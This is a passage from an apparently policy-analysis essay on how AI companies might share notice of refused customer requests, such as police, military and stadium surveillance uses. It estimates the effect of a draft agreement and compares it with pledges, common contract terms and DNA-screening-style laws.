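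That seems right, since Birch never accepted Alder's rule and Alder has no evidence that this club is dangerous. But Alder might be tempted to add a shared ground, perhaps because fans sometimes bring political banners. The intermediary could send back a notice that gave no evidence for that ground. A notice with photographs of the banners would be harder to reject, and Birch might then have to wait for Alder's answer.

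Birch did make a mistake, though, by agreeing to a contract that lets the club do far more than recognise 60 people at a gate, which is all it needs. If there is a protest outside the stadium the following spring, the club could search its recordings on behalf of the police. The draft agreement would not require a warning, because nobody would be signing a contract. Birch could have prevented this, and avoided the check, by excluding the listed uses, which the club didn't need.

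### How many deals the draft might stop

Nobody knows how often customers take a refused request to another AI company, so the inputs here are invented. Suppose it happens 30 times a year among the members. The refuser has reported 60% of those refusals by the time the second company checks, the second company recognises 80% of the reported ones, and half of the matched requests end with the second company declining:

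30 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 7.2

So the draft stops about 7 of the 30. The intermediary does not hear of 12 in time, the second company misses 3 or 4, and about 7 go ahead after a consultation. The members would hold about 14 consultations a year, while the EU's 27 governments held 35 in 2024.

Wassenaar members filed 36% of their notices on time. At that reporting rate, the draft stops only about 4. A late notice isn't the same as a missing one, but the difference matters little if the customer needs only three weeks to find another supplier.

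The weakest input is the assumption that half of the customers drop the request, because the arms export record has no figure for that share. If the true share were a tenth, the draft would stop only one or two deals a year, and members would be right to wonder whether it was worth the work. Some of the customers that members stopped would also go to an outside supplier. If a third of them did, the number of deals stopped each year would fall from 7 to about 5.

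Reporting is the step to improve first. In this calculation, a rise of ten percentage points in reporting stops 1.2 more deals a year, compared with 0.9 for the same rise in matching and 1.4 for the same rise in second companies declining. But the draft deliberately leaves the decision to decline to each company, and pushing companies towards refusal would worry a competition authority most. Better reporting mostly requires forms, deadlines and somebody to check the quarterly figures. If 90% of refusals reached the intermediary in time, the draft would stop nearly 11 deals a year, compared with 9 if matching were perfect but reporting stayed at 60%.

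This assumes that the unreported refusals are like the reported ones. The unreported ones may well be worse, since a company has the most reason to keep quiet about a refusal when the customer is powerful or the work is secret.

### Four other ways to handle the same requests

| Arrangement | Police force | Defence ministry | Football club |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement | Birch hears Alder's evidence and declines | Birch hears the evidence and sells anyway, or never learns who the client is | Birch sells after a check |
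| Separate published policies | Birch follows its own policy and may believe the story about the shop | Birch follows its own policy, which the ministry can press it to change | Birch sells |
| A pledge that binds only if rivals join | Everyone refuses, if everyone has joined | The ministry needs to keep only one company out | Birch sells, unless the pledge covers all crowds |
| Identical terms for all vendors | Little effect, unless police forces buy on common terms | All vendors allow the uses or none do, depending on the terms | No effect |
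| A legal minimum | Every seller under that law refuses, if the law forbids the search | The law binds the ministry too, if legislators are willing | Birch sells, if the law allows it |

Companies already publish separate policies, and Anthropic and OpenAI both set out limits on military use in February 2026. This arrangement costs the least and is legally the safest, but it can fail in the case of the police force. Birch may have exactly the same policy as Alder and still sell, because the customer told the two companies different stories and Birch doesn't know that.

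A pledge that binds only if rivals join solves the problem of a company that would refuse a contract if it were sure the others would too. The employees of Google and OpenAI who asked their leaders to "stand together" in February were close to proposing one, and so was Dario Amodei when he called for an industry-wide slowdown in September. Such a pledge carries antitrust risk, and a large customer can easily break it. The ministry can offer Cedar a good contract for staying out, and then Alder and Birch aren't bound either. A pledge that took effect once most of the capable sellers had joined would be harder to break, but its members would have to accept being undercut by those that hadn't joined.

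OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms as OpenAI's contract. If such terms contain real limits, the ministry can't avoid them by switching vendors, or by going through an integrator if the terms also apply to subcontractors. But the buyer usually writes the standard terms. Hegseth's earlier order to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract also imposed identical terms, but those terms removed the limits. Vendors that want common limits therefore need the customer's consent, which Alder didn't have.

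Of these arrangements, only a legal minimum binds sellers who don't want to join, at least those within the law's territory. The most developed proposals from 2026 are for DNA synthesis. Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) in January. The bill would require companies to screen orders and verify customers. The Commerce Department would have to set up audits, including surprise tests, and a company that broke the rules could owe up to $750,000.

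The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to extend screening beyond federally funded science. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) supports uniform standards on free-market grounds, arguing that they support innovation and make regulatory capture harder. California's Assembly Bill 1864 would set similar requirements within the state, but *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an opinion piece in The Scientist, objects that a patchwork of state rules would be "easy to route around", a complaint Alder could also make.

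Legislators have an easier job with DNA than they would with the three requests. Hardly anyone defends selling smallpox genes to strangers, whereas the police and the defence ministry are part of the state and can lobby for their own exceptions. If the police work for a government that wants its protesters identified, that country's legislature won't forbid the search. The sellers' home country could forbid the sale instead, which would make this a question of export control again.

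Even a strong law could leave some room for refused customers to try other sellers. The Senate bill would have companies submit information about orders for dangerous sequences to a common system, so that it can detect a customer who buys the pieces from several sellers. The bill doesn't require a company to tell the others that it has turned a customer away. Whether the system could detect a refused customer trying again depends on whether companies must also submit the orders they decline, which the bill leaves to the regulations.
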